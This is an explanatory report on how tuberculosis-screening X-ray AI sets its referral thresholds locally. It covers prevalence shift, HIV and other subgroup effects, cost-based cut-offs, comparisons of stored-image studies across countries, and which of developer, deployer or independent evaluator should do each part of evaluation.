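# Local thresholds in tuberculosis-screening AI and who should evaluate a model, its developer or its deployer

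## How X-ray software decides who is tested for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, that spreads through the air when a sick person coughs. Antibiotic treatment succeeds for about 90% of people who start it with a strain that the standard drugs can kill, yet TB still kills more people than any other single infectious agent. The latest annual estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO), summarised in *WHO report* (Smith, 2026), are that 10.6 million people fell ill with TB in 2025 and 1.13 million died of it.

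Health services diagnosed and officially reported 8.4 million people with tuberculosis in 2025, 79% of the estimated total. The other 2.2 million include people who were diagnosed but not reported, so the number never diagnosed is smaller than 2.2 million by an unknown amount. *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026) reports that thirty countries have 88% of the cases and that India alone has about a quarter. Spending on prevention, diagnosis and treatment was $6.6 billion in 2025, against a target of $22 billion a year by 2027.

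A chest X-ray can reveal TB before a person feels ill, so it can help find people who have not come to a clinic. But WHO notes in its screening guideline that many places lack trained people to read the images, and that readers often disagree with one another and even with their own earlier readings. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software reads the X-ray instead and gives it a number, the abnormality score, which is higher the more the image looks like TB.

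Somebody has to choose the cut-off score at which a person is sent for a laboratory test. The right cut-off varies from place to place, so WHO tells users to set it for their own population. This is unusual for a medical product, because the buyer has to do part of the work of making it accurate. It is not obvious who should then be responsible for the result.

### One person's path through screening

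Suppose a health team parks a van with a portable X-ray machine in a market town and invites every adult for an X-ray. WHO calls this kind of outreach active case-finding in its *Consolidated Guidelines*. One of the people who comes is a 45-year-old farmer who has had a cough for a while but would not have gone to a clinic about it.

A radiographer takes the image, and the X-ray system sends it to the CAD software, which runs on a laptop in the van or, if the internet connection is good enough, on a remote server. The software returns a score, on a scale of 0 to 1 for some products and 0 to 100 for others. It usually also returns a heatmap of the suspicious area and a label such as "TB signs present" or "TB signs absent". The label depends only on how the score compares with a cut-off, which the user can change.

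That cut-off is called the threshold, and the programme refers anyone who scores at or above it for a confirmatory test. If the farmer scores 0.58 and the programme has set the threshold at 0.50, the team asks him for sputum, the mucus that people cough up from the lungs. A laboratory then runs Xpert, a molecular test that detects the DNA of the TB bacterium within hours, or tries to grow the bacterium in a culture, which takes weeks. WHO now also accepts tongue swabs for Xpert Ultra, the newer version of the test, which should help people who cannot cough up a sample. If the result is positive, the farmer starts several months of antibiotics. CAD never makes the diagnosis by itself, a condition WHO repeated when it approved six CAD products in 2025 (*WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, reposted by the European patients' group EATG, 2025).

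If the programme had set its threshold at 0.60, the farmer would have gone home untested, and the programme would have had no record of missing him. A programme that tests only people above its threshold learns about its false alarms from negative laboratory results, but it learns almost nothing about its missed cases unless it deliberately tests some people with low scores. A low TB score also does not mean that a person's lungs are healthy. When WHO's guideline group reviewed CAD, it had no data on how well the software recognises other lung diseases, which a human reader might notice.

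Not every programme gives the software this much authority. WHO's 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, describes four arrangements. CAD can replace the human reader, as in the farmer's case. It can read every image while a human rereads some of them, for instance all the abnormal ones and a tenth of the normal ones. It can act as a first filter, with a human making the final call on every image above the threshold. Or a human and the software can read every image in parallel, with a referral if either finds something. A human who can veto referrals will cut the number of laboratory tests, so a programme with such a reader can use a lower threshold than one without.

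### What the score means, and how to measure accuracy

A score of 0.58 does not mean a 58% chance of TB. *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*, a 2021 guide from the Stop TB Partnership, a UN-hosted body that coordinates TB work, cautions that doubling the score, say from 0.2 to 0.4, may not double the likelihood of TB. A score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in two companies' products, or in two versions of one product, because developers build and train each neural network separately and the scores are spread differently along the scale.

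Users judge CAD by its results at a given threshold, so they need to know who really has TB. The test they treat as the truth is called the reference standard, here a sputum culture or Xpert. This standard is good but has gaps, because doctors diagnose some people with TB even though the laboratory finds no bacteria. WHO's recommendation on CAD does not necessarily apply to these cases, because its analysis covered only laboratory-confirmed TB.

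Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

How much this matters depends on how common TB is among the people being X-rayed. WHO distinguishes two uses of CAD. Screening means testing people who have not sought care, like the farmer. Triage means sorting patients who come to a health facility with symptoms or other signs. WHO puts the share of people with TB at under 5% in screening and at 10–20% in triage. The table gives invented figures for 10,000 people in each situation, assuming the laboratory test makes no mistakes.

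| Situation | Sensitivity / specificity | People with TB | Found | Missed | Healthy people sent for a test | Tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, 1% have TB, lower threshold | 90% / 70% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 2,970 | 34 |
| Screening, 1% have TB, higher threshold | 80% / 85% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1,485 | 20 |
| Triage, 15% have TB, lower threshold | 90% / 70% | 1,500 | 1,350 | 150 | 2,550 | 3 |

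In the screening programme, the higher threshold roughly halves the laboratory's work and leaves ten more people with untreated TB. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a test costs, how many the laboratory can run in a week and what else the programme would do with the money. With the same software and the same accuracy, the triage clinic needs about a tenth as many tests per case, though in practice the accuracy would probably differ. WHO points out that screening tends to find disease at an earlier stage, so matching the clinic's sensitivity and specificity may require a different threshold or may not be possible at any threshold.

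Nearly every study of CAD also includes the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold, and the area under it measures how well the scores separate people with TB from people without it over all thresholds together. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with TB has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The Stop TB Partnership lists AUCs of 0.85 to 0.91 for five commercial products on people with symptoms in Bangladesh, which is good but well short of perfect.

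The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show where the threshold should be. If a developer released a new version that halved every score, the AUC would stay the same, but a programme that kept its old threshold would refer far fewer people. A high AUC is a reason to think that a good threshold exists, but someone still has to find it.

### Developer, deployer and independent evaluator

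Three kinds of organisation are involved. The first, the developer, builds the software. The best-known developers of TB products are Delft Imaging in the Netherlands, which sells CAD4TB; Qure.ai in India, which sells qXR; and Lunit in South Korea, which sells INSIGHT CXR.

The deployer is the organisation that uses the software on people. In TB screening this is usually a national TB programme or a charity rather than a hospital department. WHO wrote its toolkit for national programmes and "other implementers", and the case studies in the Stop TB Partnership's guide include outreach to remote communities in Nigeria and to coal miners in Pakistan. A deployer's size affects how well it can measure the software's accuracy. If 1% of people have TB, a clinic that screens 1,000 people a year will see about ten cases, too few to tell a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80%. A national programme can,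 at least in principle, collect enough cases to measure sensitivity. The deployers in this field may therefore be better placed to evaluate a model than most organisations that buy AI.

The independent evaluator tests the software without building it or using it on people. WHO considers it essential that evaluators withhold their image libraries from developers. This is the main safeguard, because a model can do very well on X-rays that its developer used in training and much worse on new ones. WHO's guideline group, which met in 2020, looked at three independent evaluations of CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR without knowing which product was which. The evaluators had set each product to 90% sensitivity and compared its specificity with that of human readers in the same studies. The specificity ranges for software and humans overlapped so much that the group saw little difference between them.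 In 2021 WHO recommended that programmes may use CAD in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. WHO (2025) has kept this conditional recommendation.

These roles overlap somewhat in practice. By 2021 CAD4TB had the most published evidence of any product, but the Stop TB Partnership left most of those publications out of its summary because they had authors with links to the manufacturer. The Partnership also has several roles of its own. It funds programmes that use CAD and lists CAD products in its procurement catalogue, and the coordinator of its guide, Zhi Zhen Qin, also led comparisons of competing products. This doesn't mean the comparisons are wrong, and the Partnership gains nothing obvious if one product performs better than another, but it does have some stake in CAD as a whole being useful.

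### The jobs inside "evaluation"

People who argue about who should evaluate a model often have different tasks in mind. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), a review with a co-author from WHO, treats several of these tasks separately.

- Testing discrimination, which means finding out whether the scores separate people with TB from people without it at all. This takes X-rays with known laboratory results that the developer has never seen. The images can come from an archive, and one evaluator can run many products on the same set.
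- Setting the threshold from local data. WHO's documents call this "calibration", which is unfortunate, because statisticians use that word for something else: adjusting scores until they match observed frequencies, so that 10% of people with a score of 0.1 have the disease. That is probability calibration, and a programme can choose a perfectly sensible threshold without it. What the programme does need is local validation, a measurement of the finished model's accuracy on its own population.
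- Checking subgroups. Old TB leaves scars, and Nguyen and colleagues note that people who have had the disease before may get high scores when they are no longer ill. People with HIV and older people can have unusual X-rays, which affects sensitivity. An average over everyone can hide both problems.
- Monitoring after the start. The population changes, a district buys a different X-ray machine, or the developer updates the software. Updates come fast: all three products that WHO's group reviewed in 2020 had newer versions by the time the Stop TB Partnership published its guide in 2021.
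- Signing off, when a named party decides, on stated evidence, that a model may go on sale or that a programme may use it for a particular purpose. There can be several sign-offs for one product, by the company, a regulator, WHO and a health ministry, and each may rest on the assumption that another party has checked more than it has.

The WHO toolkit is for users who have already decided to adopt CAD and have the X-ray equipment, staff and laboratory in place. They need to know which threshold to use, not whether the software can match a human reader. Choosing a threshold requires data from their own patients and laboratory, which the developer doesn't have. But a district health office can't see what changed inside the software between two versions, and may not be told that anything changed. Which of these evaluations should be done by the developer, which by the deployer, and which by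 somebody independent of both?

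## Why one threshold does not suit every population

How a developer and a deployer should divide the evaluation depends on why the right threshold varies between places. If two places differed only in how common TB is, the developer could publish a formula and each programme could enter its local prevalence. If the X-rays of people with and without TB also differ between the places, someone has to collect local X-rays and laboratory results. Prevalence and X-rays both vary, often together, and simple arithmetic can separate their effects on the threshold.

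### One cut through two sets of scores

People with TB tend to get higher abnormality scores than people without it, but the two groups' scores overlap. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 products on a South African sample. In that sample, the median CAD4TB score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 70 for people with laboratory-confirmed TB and 2 for the others. Yet a quarter of the people with TB scored 27 or less, and a quarter of the others scored 18 or more.

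A threshold *t* is a vertical line through both histograms, and the programme refers everyone who scores *t* or higher. Sensitivity is the share of the TB histogram at or above *t*, and specificity is the share of the non-TB histogram below *t*.

Each of these uses one histogram, and only its shape. If twice as many people had TB but their scores were spread in the same way, neither number would change. The positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of referred people who turn out to have TB, also depends on how many people are in each histogram. Write π for the prevalence, the fraction of the people X-rayed who have TB. Then:

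PPV = (π × sensitivity) / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the number of cases found divided by the sum of cases found and false alarms. One divided by the PPV is the number of confirmatory tests per case found.

Two real operating points for CAD4TB, both from the South African sample, show what a choice of threshold involves. A threshold of 3 gave 89.9% sensitivity and 55.7% specificity, and a threshold of 12 gave 81.0% and 70.6%. Qin and colleagues modelled a population of 9,000 people with a prevalence of 2%, which means 180 people with TB and 8,820 without. Applying the formulas to that population gives:

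| | Threshold 3 | Threshold 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 162 | 146 |
| Cases missed | 18 | 34 |
| Needless tests | 3,907 | 2,593 |
| PPV | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Tests per case found | 25 | 19 |

The last row is a poor guide to choosing a threshold because it gives an average. Lowering the threshold from 12 to 3 finds 16 more cases but adds 1,314 needless tests, or 82 for each additional case. A programme might accept an average of 25 tests per case without noticing that the last 16 cases take 82 each.

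These figures are rough. The difference in sensitivity comes from about 23 of the 258 people with TB in the sample, who scored between the two thresholds. The sample also included only people who had reported symptoms or whose X-ray had looked abnormal to a survey doctor. This left out many healthy people with low scores, so specificity would probably be higher, and needless tests fewer, in a van that X-rays everybody.

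### When a test is worth doing

Whether 82 needless tests is too many for one case depends on what a test costs and what a found case is worth. Take one person whose probability of TB, given the score, is *p*. Let *B* be the benefit of finding a case that would otherwise go unfound, such as earlier treatment and fewer people infected. Let *H* be the harm of a needless test, which includes the cartridge, the laboratory's time and the person's trouble. Referral does more good than harm on average when

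*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *B* gives *p* / (1 − *p*) > *H* / *B*. The programme should therefore refer a person when the odds of TB exceed the ratio of the harm of a needless test to the benefit of a found case. Solving for *p* gives a cut-off of *H* / (*H* + *B*), which is nearly equal to *H* / *B* when *H* is much smaller than *B*. If the benefit of a found case is 49 times the harm of a needless test, *H* / *B* is 2.04% and the exact cut-off is 2%.

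The reasoning goes back to Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derived two cut-offs. Below the first, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the second, the doctor should treat without testing. Screening with CAD uses only the first because the software never makes the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn in *The threshold model revisited* that the classic formula counts the same thing twice when a disease is defined by the event that treatment should prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot. That problem doesn't arise for laboratory-confirmed TB.

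In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) applied a cut-off of 2% in Uganda, which means being willing to do up to 50 tests to find one more case. The X-rays and laboratory results cannot determine whether 50 is the right number. A programme with a fixed supply of cartridges has less freedom to choose. If it tests the people with the highest probabilities first, its cut-off is the probability of the last person it has a cartridge for, even if nobody has written it down.

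To compare whole thresholds, one can add up the good and the harm over everybody screened. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use a quantity called net benefit:

Net benefit = sensitivity × π − (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) × *w*

Here *w* is the odds at the chosen cut-off, or 1/49 for a cut-off of 2%. The result is measured in true cases, so each needless test subtracts 1/49 of a case. In the population of 9,000, threshold 3 finds 162 cases, and its false alarms subtract the equivalent of 80, leaving 82. Threshold 12 finds 146 cases and its false alarms subtract 53, leaving 93, so it is the better of the two. If the programme were willing to do 99 needless tests to find one case, the totals would be 122 and 120, and threshold 3 would be slightly better. Two programmes with the same software and identical patients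 can therefore disagree about the threshold without either having made a mistake.

### When only the prevalence changes

If TB is more common in the next district but presents in the same way, both histograms keep their shape and only the number of people in each changes. Statisticians call this label shift, or prior probability shift. Sensitivity and specificity at any threshold stay the same, but the positive predictive value rises.

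The best threshold moves too, at least for a programme that weighs costs. A person's odds of TB after the X-ray are the odds before it, π / (1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score, which is how many times more common that score is among people with TB than among people without. The best threshold is the score at which this product equals *w*, so at the threshold:

Likelihood ratio = *w* × (1 − π) / π

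The threshold should be lower where TB is more common, because a doubtful X-ray there is more likely to indicate TB. Suppose a programme's cut-off is a 2% probability of TB. If 1% of the people it screens have TB, the threshold should be the score that is twice as common among people with TB as among people without it. At a clinic where 15% have TB, the threshold should be the score that is only about a ninth as common among people with TB as among people without it.

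This is why the better of the two CAD4TB thresholds depends on prevalence. Lowering the threshold from 12 to 3 gains 8.9 points of sensitivity and loses 14.9 points of specificity at any prevalence, but prevalence determines how many people each point applies to. The change adds 82 needless tests per additional case found at 2% prevalence, 49 at 3.3% and fewer than 10 at 15%. A programme with the 2% cut-off, which accepts up to 49 needless tests per additional case, should therefore prefer threshold 12 below a prevalence of 3.3% and threshold 3 above it.

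Programmes often choose thresholds in other ways. If the goal is simply 90% sensitivity, a change in prevalence alone does not require a new threshold, though it changes the number of tests per case. Another popular method is to pick the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The online tool that accompanies WHO's toolkit plots this index, with a warning to consider the programme's priorities as well. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, class it as a measure of accuracy rather than usefulness. The index gives a point of sensitivity and a point of specificity equal weight, however many people each applies to. In the formula above, this means setting the cut-off equal to the prevalence. A programme that follows the index in effect accepts up to 49 needless tests to find a case when 2% of people have TB, but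 fewer than six when 15% do. It is hard to see why a case found in a higher-prevalence clinic should be worth so much less.

Correcting for prevalence is easy if the software's output is a true probability. The programme takes the odds that the model gives, divides them by the prevalence odds in the data on which the model's probabilities are based, and multiplies by its own prevalence odds:

New odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

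Developers often train on collections in which disease is much more common than in real life, because a model learns little from a thousand normal images and three abnormal ones. If half the people in such a collection had TB, a predicted probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. Where prevalence is 2%, those odds fall to about 0.005, a probability of roughly 0.5%. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) recommends this kind of correction because it needs no new model.

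A threshold can become unsuitable even when only the prevalence of disease changes. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 30 medical image tasks, including some with X-rays, and applied them to test sets in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. As the imbalance grew, the probabilities became less accurate and cut-offs tuned on the balanced development data no longer worked well. Adjusting the outputs using only an estimate of the new prevalence reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%. Of 53 earlier papers that used the same data, only one mentioned recalibration.

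The correction assumes, though, that X-rays of people with TB look the same in both places, and that X-rays of people without it do too. Godau and colleagues made their imbalanced test sets by drawing different numbers of images from the same pool, so the assumption was bound to hold in their experiment. They still call validation on data from the new setting indispensable. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that the model's output must also be a meaningful probability. A CAD score is not one, so a programme would have to convert it first.

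Lastly, the programme must know its own prevalence, which it can estimate from the scores alone, without any laboratory results. It starts with the old prevalence, uses the average of everyone's predicted probabilities as the new prevalence, corrects all the probabilities to match, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), a paper about a different kind of classifier, this estimate got worse as the model's probabilities became less accurate, but using it was still much better than making no correction.

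### When the X-rays change

Local X-ray studies are needed mainly because populations differ in more than TB prevalence, and HIV is the clearest example. Much of what an X-ray shows in TB is damage from the body's own immune response. The TB researcher Stephen Lawn explained in an interview, *Video Q&A*, that HIV weakens this response, so there is less inflammation, less damaged tissue and a less typical image. The model's scores for people with TB are therefore lower, and at a fixed threshold more of them go home without further testing.

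*Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a validation study in Zambia that found 90% sensitivity and 72% specificity in people without HIV, and 82% sensitivity and 65% specificity in people with HIV, at the same threshold. The size of the effect depends on the software. The paper also cites an analysis of pooled patient data that found sensitivity was about 13 percentage points lower in people with HIV for particular versions of CAD4TB and qXR, with no clear loss for Lunit's product. The South African comparison found no significant difference by HIV status for any product, but it included only 65 people who had both HIV and TB, so it could easily have missed one.

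Scars from earlier TB and marks from other lung conditions raise the scores of people without active disease. Older people have had more time to develop them. In Uganda, Sung and colleagues found confirmed TB in about the same share of people over and under 40 (0.8% and 0.7%), but 26% of the older group scored 0.1 or more on qXR's scale of 0 to 1, compared with 9% of the younger group.

A programme sees only the mixture. Its overall sensitivity is a weighted average over groups:

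Overall sensitivity = (share of group 1 × sensitivity in group 1) + (share of group 2 × sensitivity in group 2) + …

Overall sensitivity is the average of each group's sensitivity, weighted by the group's share of the people with TB, not of everyone screened. Overall specificity is weighted by each group's share of the people without TB. The two shares differ for people with HIV, who are more likely to get TB. In the South African sample, 25% of people with TB were known to have HIV, compared with 15% of those without TB.

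In this invented example, two districts differ only in the share of people with TB who also have HIV, which is 10% in the first and 60% in the second. Both use the same software and threshold to screen 10,000 people each, of whom 200 (2%) have TB. Sensitivity is 90% in people without HIV and 75% in people with it, and specificity is 70% for everyone.

In the first district the overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 75% = 88.5%. In the second it is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 75% = 81%. The software therefore finds 177 of the 200 cases in the first district and 162 of the 200 in the second. Correcting for prevalence would not remove this difference, because both districts have the same prevalence. For any given kind of patient, the software is equally sensitive in both districts.

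The second district would have trouble noticing that it misses 15 more cases than the first, because it never tests those people. Both districts send 2,940 healthy people for a test. With the true cases added, the totals are 3,117 and 3,102, or 31% of everyone screened in each place. The PPV is 5.7% in the first district and 5.2% in the second, a gap that a manager could put down to slightly less TB in the area.

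A developer or an independent evaluator could publish sensitivity and specificity for each group, and each programme could then calculate a weighted average using each group's share of the people it screens. This would be better than one average for everybody, but it works only if each group's figures hold from place to place, and Chen and colleagues caution against treating differences between groups as corrections that can be applied elsewhere. People with HIV in one country may come for screening at an earlier stage of illness than in another. WHO's toolkit adds that smoking, which may be more common in cities, can affect the texture of the lungs. A programme may also not know the size of each group. In Uganda, 45% of the people screened either did not know their HIV status or declined to disclose it.

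Some differences between populations are also hard to label. Sensitivity in the pooled analysis was 12 to 17 percentage points lower for people with too few bacteria in their sputum to see under a microscope than for people with more. This milder disease makes up more of the TB seen in outreach, so moving from a clinic to a van changes both the prevalence and the histograms, and the two changes can shift the threshold in opposite directions. Lower prevalence raises the threshold under the cost-based rule if nothing else changes, but a programme that wants to keep 90% sensitivity has to lower its threshold when the disease is milder.

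### What moving the threshold cannot do

Changing the threshold moves the programme to another point on the same ROC curve. It does not change the curve, which depends on how much the two histograms overlap.

WHO's target for a triage test is at least 90% sensitivity and at least 70% specificity. In the South African sample, CAD4TB at a threshold of 3 almost reached the sensitivity target but fell 14 points short on specificity. At a threshold of 12, it met the specificity target but fell nine points short on sensitivity. No threshold in between met both targets, so a programme that needs both has to find another product or another way of selecting people.

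Adjusting the threshold helps least in groups where the scores of people with and without TB overlap most. Chen and colleagues report that two CAD systems, set to about 90% sensitivity, had a specificity of around 60% in people who had never had TB but only 22% to 24% in people who had. Raising the threshold for this second group would spare some of them a needless test, but it would also miss some whose disease had come back. For people with earlier TB, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the new X-ray with old ones, which adds information that the score lacks.

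Setting separate thresholds for different groups leaves the curve within each group unchanged, but it can improve the overall result because age and sex can add information that the score leaves out. The reasoning is the same as for the cost-based rule. If a programme tests young men down to a 4% probability of TB and older women down to 1%, moving 100 tests from women near their cut-off to men near theirs finds about three more cases. In Uganda, the score at which 2% of people had TB ranged from 0.47 for men under 40 to 0.89 for women of 40 and over. Despite this wide range, separate thresholds raised sensitivity by only about two percentage points at the same specificity.

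Converting scores into probabilities doesn't raise the ROC curve either, because it keeps people in the same order. Raising the curve requires changing the model. This has been tried for children, for whom WHO does not recommend CAD. *Applications and prospects of artificial intelligence in the auxiliary diagnosis*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 620 children under 13 in which further training raised CAD4TB's AUC from 0.58 to 0.72. At 0.58 the scores were not much better than chance, and no threshold could have made them useful. At 0.72 a threshold could be of some use, but the AUC is still far below what the better products achieve in adults.

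Retraining also has a limit, because some TB barely shows on an X-ray. Chen and colleagues cite a survey in rural South Africa in which expert radiologists read the X-rays of 19 out of 99 people with confirmed TB as normal. A better model might pick up some of these cases but can't be relied on to find them all. For people at high risk, it is safer to offer the laboratory test whatever the score. *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches for Tuberculosis in People Living with HIV*, another 2026 review, advises that a negative CAD result should not rule out TB in people with HIV when a doctor still has good reason to suspect it.

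### Who can set, convert and retrain

Setting a threshold changes the score that triggers a referral but not the software. It requires scores and laboratory results from the programme's own patients, including some with low scores, and a decision about how many tests it is worth doing to find one case. Whoever pays for the tests and is responsible for missed cases should make that decision, and a developer has no special knowledge of it.

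The developer may still have to change the threshold. The Stop TB Partnership's training module *Introduction to Threshold Selection* states that only the manufacturer can modify the threshold inside the software, so some programmes can only request a change. A programme that receives the numerical score can instead apply its own cut-off and ignore the label on the screen, but this is clumsy, and staff in a busy van may follow the label anyway.

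Probability calibration needs the same kind of data but usually more of it. The simplest method is to group people by score and count how many in each group have TB. Flores and colleagues show that, for a single decision, the probabilities only have to be right at the cut-off, with people above it having more than, say, a 2% chance of disease and people below it less. A programme therefore only needs to find the score at which 2% of its people have TB. Converting every score to a probability becomes useful when the price of a test falls or TB becomes rarer, because the programme can then work out a new threshold without another study.

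Anyone with scores and laboratory results can do the conversion, including an independent evaluator with an archive of X-rays. But the result will reflect the archive's prevalence and mix of patients. The programme can correct for prevalence with the odds formula. To find out whether the difference in patient mix matters, it has to compare scores from its own patients, both with and without TB, against those in the archive. That comparison requires most of the data the programme would need to set the threshold directly.

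Retraining is realistically a job for the developer, which has the model's internal parameters, the training images and the engineers. A programme can help by sending X-rays with laboratory results, especially from groups the developer has little data on. The retrained model will have a new spread of scores, so the programme has to set its threshold again. It should keep some X-rays back for this, because it can't use the ones the model has already learned from.

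## Comparisons on stored X-rays: countries, software versions and patient groups

The cheapest way to measure how much thresholds differ in practice is to run finished software on stored X-rays that already have laboratory results. With one archive, an evaluator can compare a dozen products, compare a new version with an old one, and split the scores by age or HIV status, without calling patients back. Most of the published evidence on thresholds comes from studies like this. They consistently show that a threshold from one place can fail badly in another, but their explanations are much less consistent, partly because each team built its archive differently.

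### Twelve products on the same images

In the South African comparison by Qin and colleagues, 12 products read the same X-rays, and their developers had almost no part in the study. The images came from a national TB survey that screened 35,191 people between 2017 and 2019 and asked for sputum from the 9,066 who had symptoms or a suspicious X-ray. From those with usable records, the comparison included all 258 people with confirmed TB and a random sample of 516 people without it.

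A third of the people in this case-control sample have TB, far more than in any real screening programme. That alone does not bias sensitivity or specificity, since sensitivity is calculated only from people with TB and specificity only from people without it. The team ran the software itself, and developers saw none of the images except four test files, which the team left out of the sample. Three of the 13 companies it invited declined, and two others asked to join. A company that expects to do badly has a reason to decline, so the 12 products tested may be slightly better than those on offer overall.

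Lunit's INSIGHT CXR and Nexus, a South African product built on a Google model, had the highest AUCs, at 0.90. The three weakest products had AUCs below 0.80. The table shows six of the 12 products, with CAD4TB's scores converted to a scale of 0 to 1.

| Product | AUC | Threshold for about 90% sensitivity | Specificity at that threshold | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT CXR | 0.90 | 0.07 | 68% | 80% |
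| Nexus | 0.90 | 0.48 | 67% | 89% |
| qXR | 0.88 | 0.18 | 62% | 81% |
| JF CXR-2 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 63% | 86% |
| ChestEye | 0.84–0.86 | 0.08 | 61% | under 50% |
| CAD4TB | 0.84–0.86 | 0.03 | 56% | 64% |

Some manufacturers recommend the middle of the scale as a threshold. In this sample, that threshold would find 89% of the cases with Nexus but fewer than half with ChestEye, although their specificities differ by only six percentage points when each product has a suitable threshold. A country with several products can't use the same threshold for all of them.

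The products also differ in how much a wrong threshold affects sensitivity. With INSIGHT CXR, Nexus, JF CXR-2 and qXR, sensitivity stayed above 70% until the threshold reached 0.7 or 0.8. With CAD4TB and ChestEye, it fell almost in a straight line as the threshold rose. The AUC doesn't measure this difference. A programme that has no data of its own yet might sensibly prefer a product less affected by a wrong threshold to one with a slightly higher AUC.

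Small gaps in the table may be due to chance. Qin and colleagues calculate that they needed 291 people with TB to compare 12 products properly, but they had 258.

### Thresholds borrowed from another study

An earlier evaluation in Bangladesh found that version 7 of CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 50, the developer's default. When Qin and colleagues applied the same version and threshold to the South African images, sensitivity was 64.0%. Of the 258 people with TB, the software would have flagged about 165, instead of the 232 expected at 90% sensitivity.

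They repeated the exercise with thresholds from Viet Nam. In *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2021) had run 12 products on the X-rays of 1,032 people from mobile screening in Ho Chi Minh City. They set each product's threshold to match the 95.5% sensitivity of a TB doctor with over 30 years' experience. In the South African sample, the same thresholds gave sensitivities of 83% for qXR, 76% for InferRead and 66% for CAD4TB.

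Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, found much the same among 501 people with TB and 938 without, from five community screening studies in South Africa. CAD4TB had a sensitivity of 62.1% at the developer's threshold of 50, and reached 90% only when the threshold was lowered to 5. This agreement is weaker evidence because the five studies appear to include the national survey that Qin and colleagues used.

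Whether 62% counts as a failure depends on the programme's priorities. Scott and colleagues modelled 10,000 people, 1% of whom have TB, and assumed that the confirmatory Xpert test misses about a third of the cases it is given. A threshold of 50 leads to 1,082 Xpert tests and 40 confirmed cases, while a threshold of 5 leads to 5,545 tests and 59 cases. The average cost per case found and started on treatment rises from $2,207 to $3,745 at the lower threshold, but each of the 19 additional cases costs about $6,900 and takes around 235 tests. A programme that accepts at most 50 tests per additional case, as in the Uganda analysis, would reject the threshold of 5 and might do better with the developer's default.

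Two omissions count in favour of the lower threshold. The model leaves out the people infected by missed cases, though preventing those infections is a large part of the reason for screening. The sample also leaves out people who screened negative, most of whom were probably healthy with low scores, so the estimated number of needless tests is probably too high. However, the cases that a moderately higher threshold misses seem to be less infectious. Among 44 people who were probably infectious, judging by their sputum, their cough or cavities in their lungs, a threshold of 5 caught all of them and a threshold of 17 caught 93%. That is encouraging, but the test is a little circular, since the software is designed to detect signs such as cavities.

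### Why the southern African thresholds are so low

The X-rays behind the Bangladeshi threshold of 50 came from 24,079 people who had gone to three TB screening centres in Dhaka, some on referral, according to AuntMinnie's trade news report *AI could help diagnose TB in developing countries*. This is triage, or close to it, whereas the South African archives come from community screening. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds of patient, pooling 1,220 clinic patients with symptoms in South Africa and Lesotho with 5,304 people from Lesotho's national survey. The next table lists the thresholds for version 7 of CAD4TB, on its scale of 0 to 100.

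| Whose X-rays | Threshold | Sensitivity there |
|---|---|---|
| People at TB centres, Dhaka | 50 | 90% |
| Mobile screening, Ho Chi Minh City (Codlin and colleagues) | 47 | 95.5% |
| Clinic patients with symptoms, South Africa and Lesotho (Nzimande and colleagues) | 27 | 90% |
| National survey, Lesotho (Nzimande and colleagues) | 16 | 90% |
| National survey, Lesotho (a second analysis, which Scott and colleagues cite) | 9 | 90% |
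| Community screening, South Africa (Scott and colleagues) | 5 | 90% |
| National survey, South Africa (Qin and colleagues) | 3 | 90% |

The difference between screening and triage seems to explain the low thresholds better than HIV does. In the data of Nzimande and colleagues, clinic patients needed a higher threshold than survey participants, as one would expect if people with symptoms have more advanced disease. In both of the South African samples, 57% of the people with TB reported no symptoms. HIV is common in southern Africa and was almost absent from the Vietnamese archive (two people in 1,032), but it would have to lower the threshold to explain the difference. Nzimande and colleagues found the opposite, with people with HIV needing a higher threshold than people without it (29 against 9).

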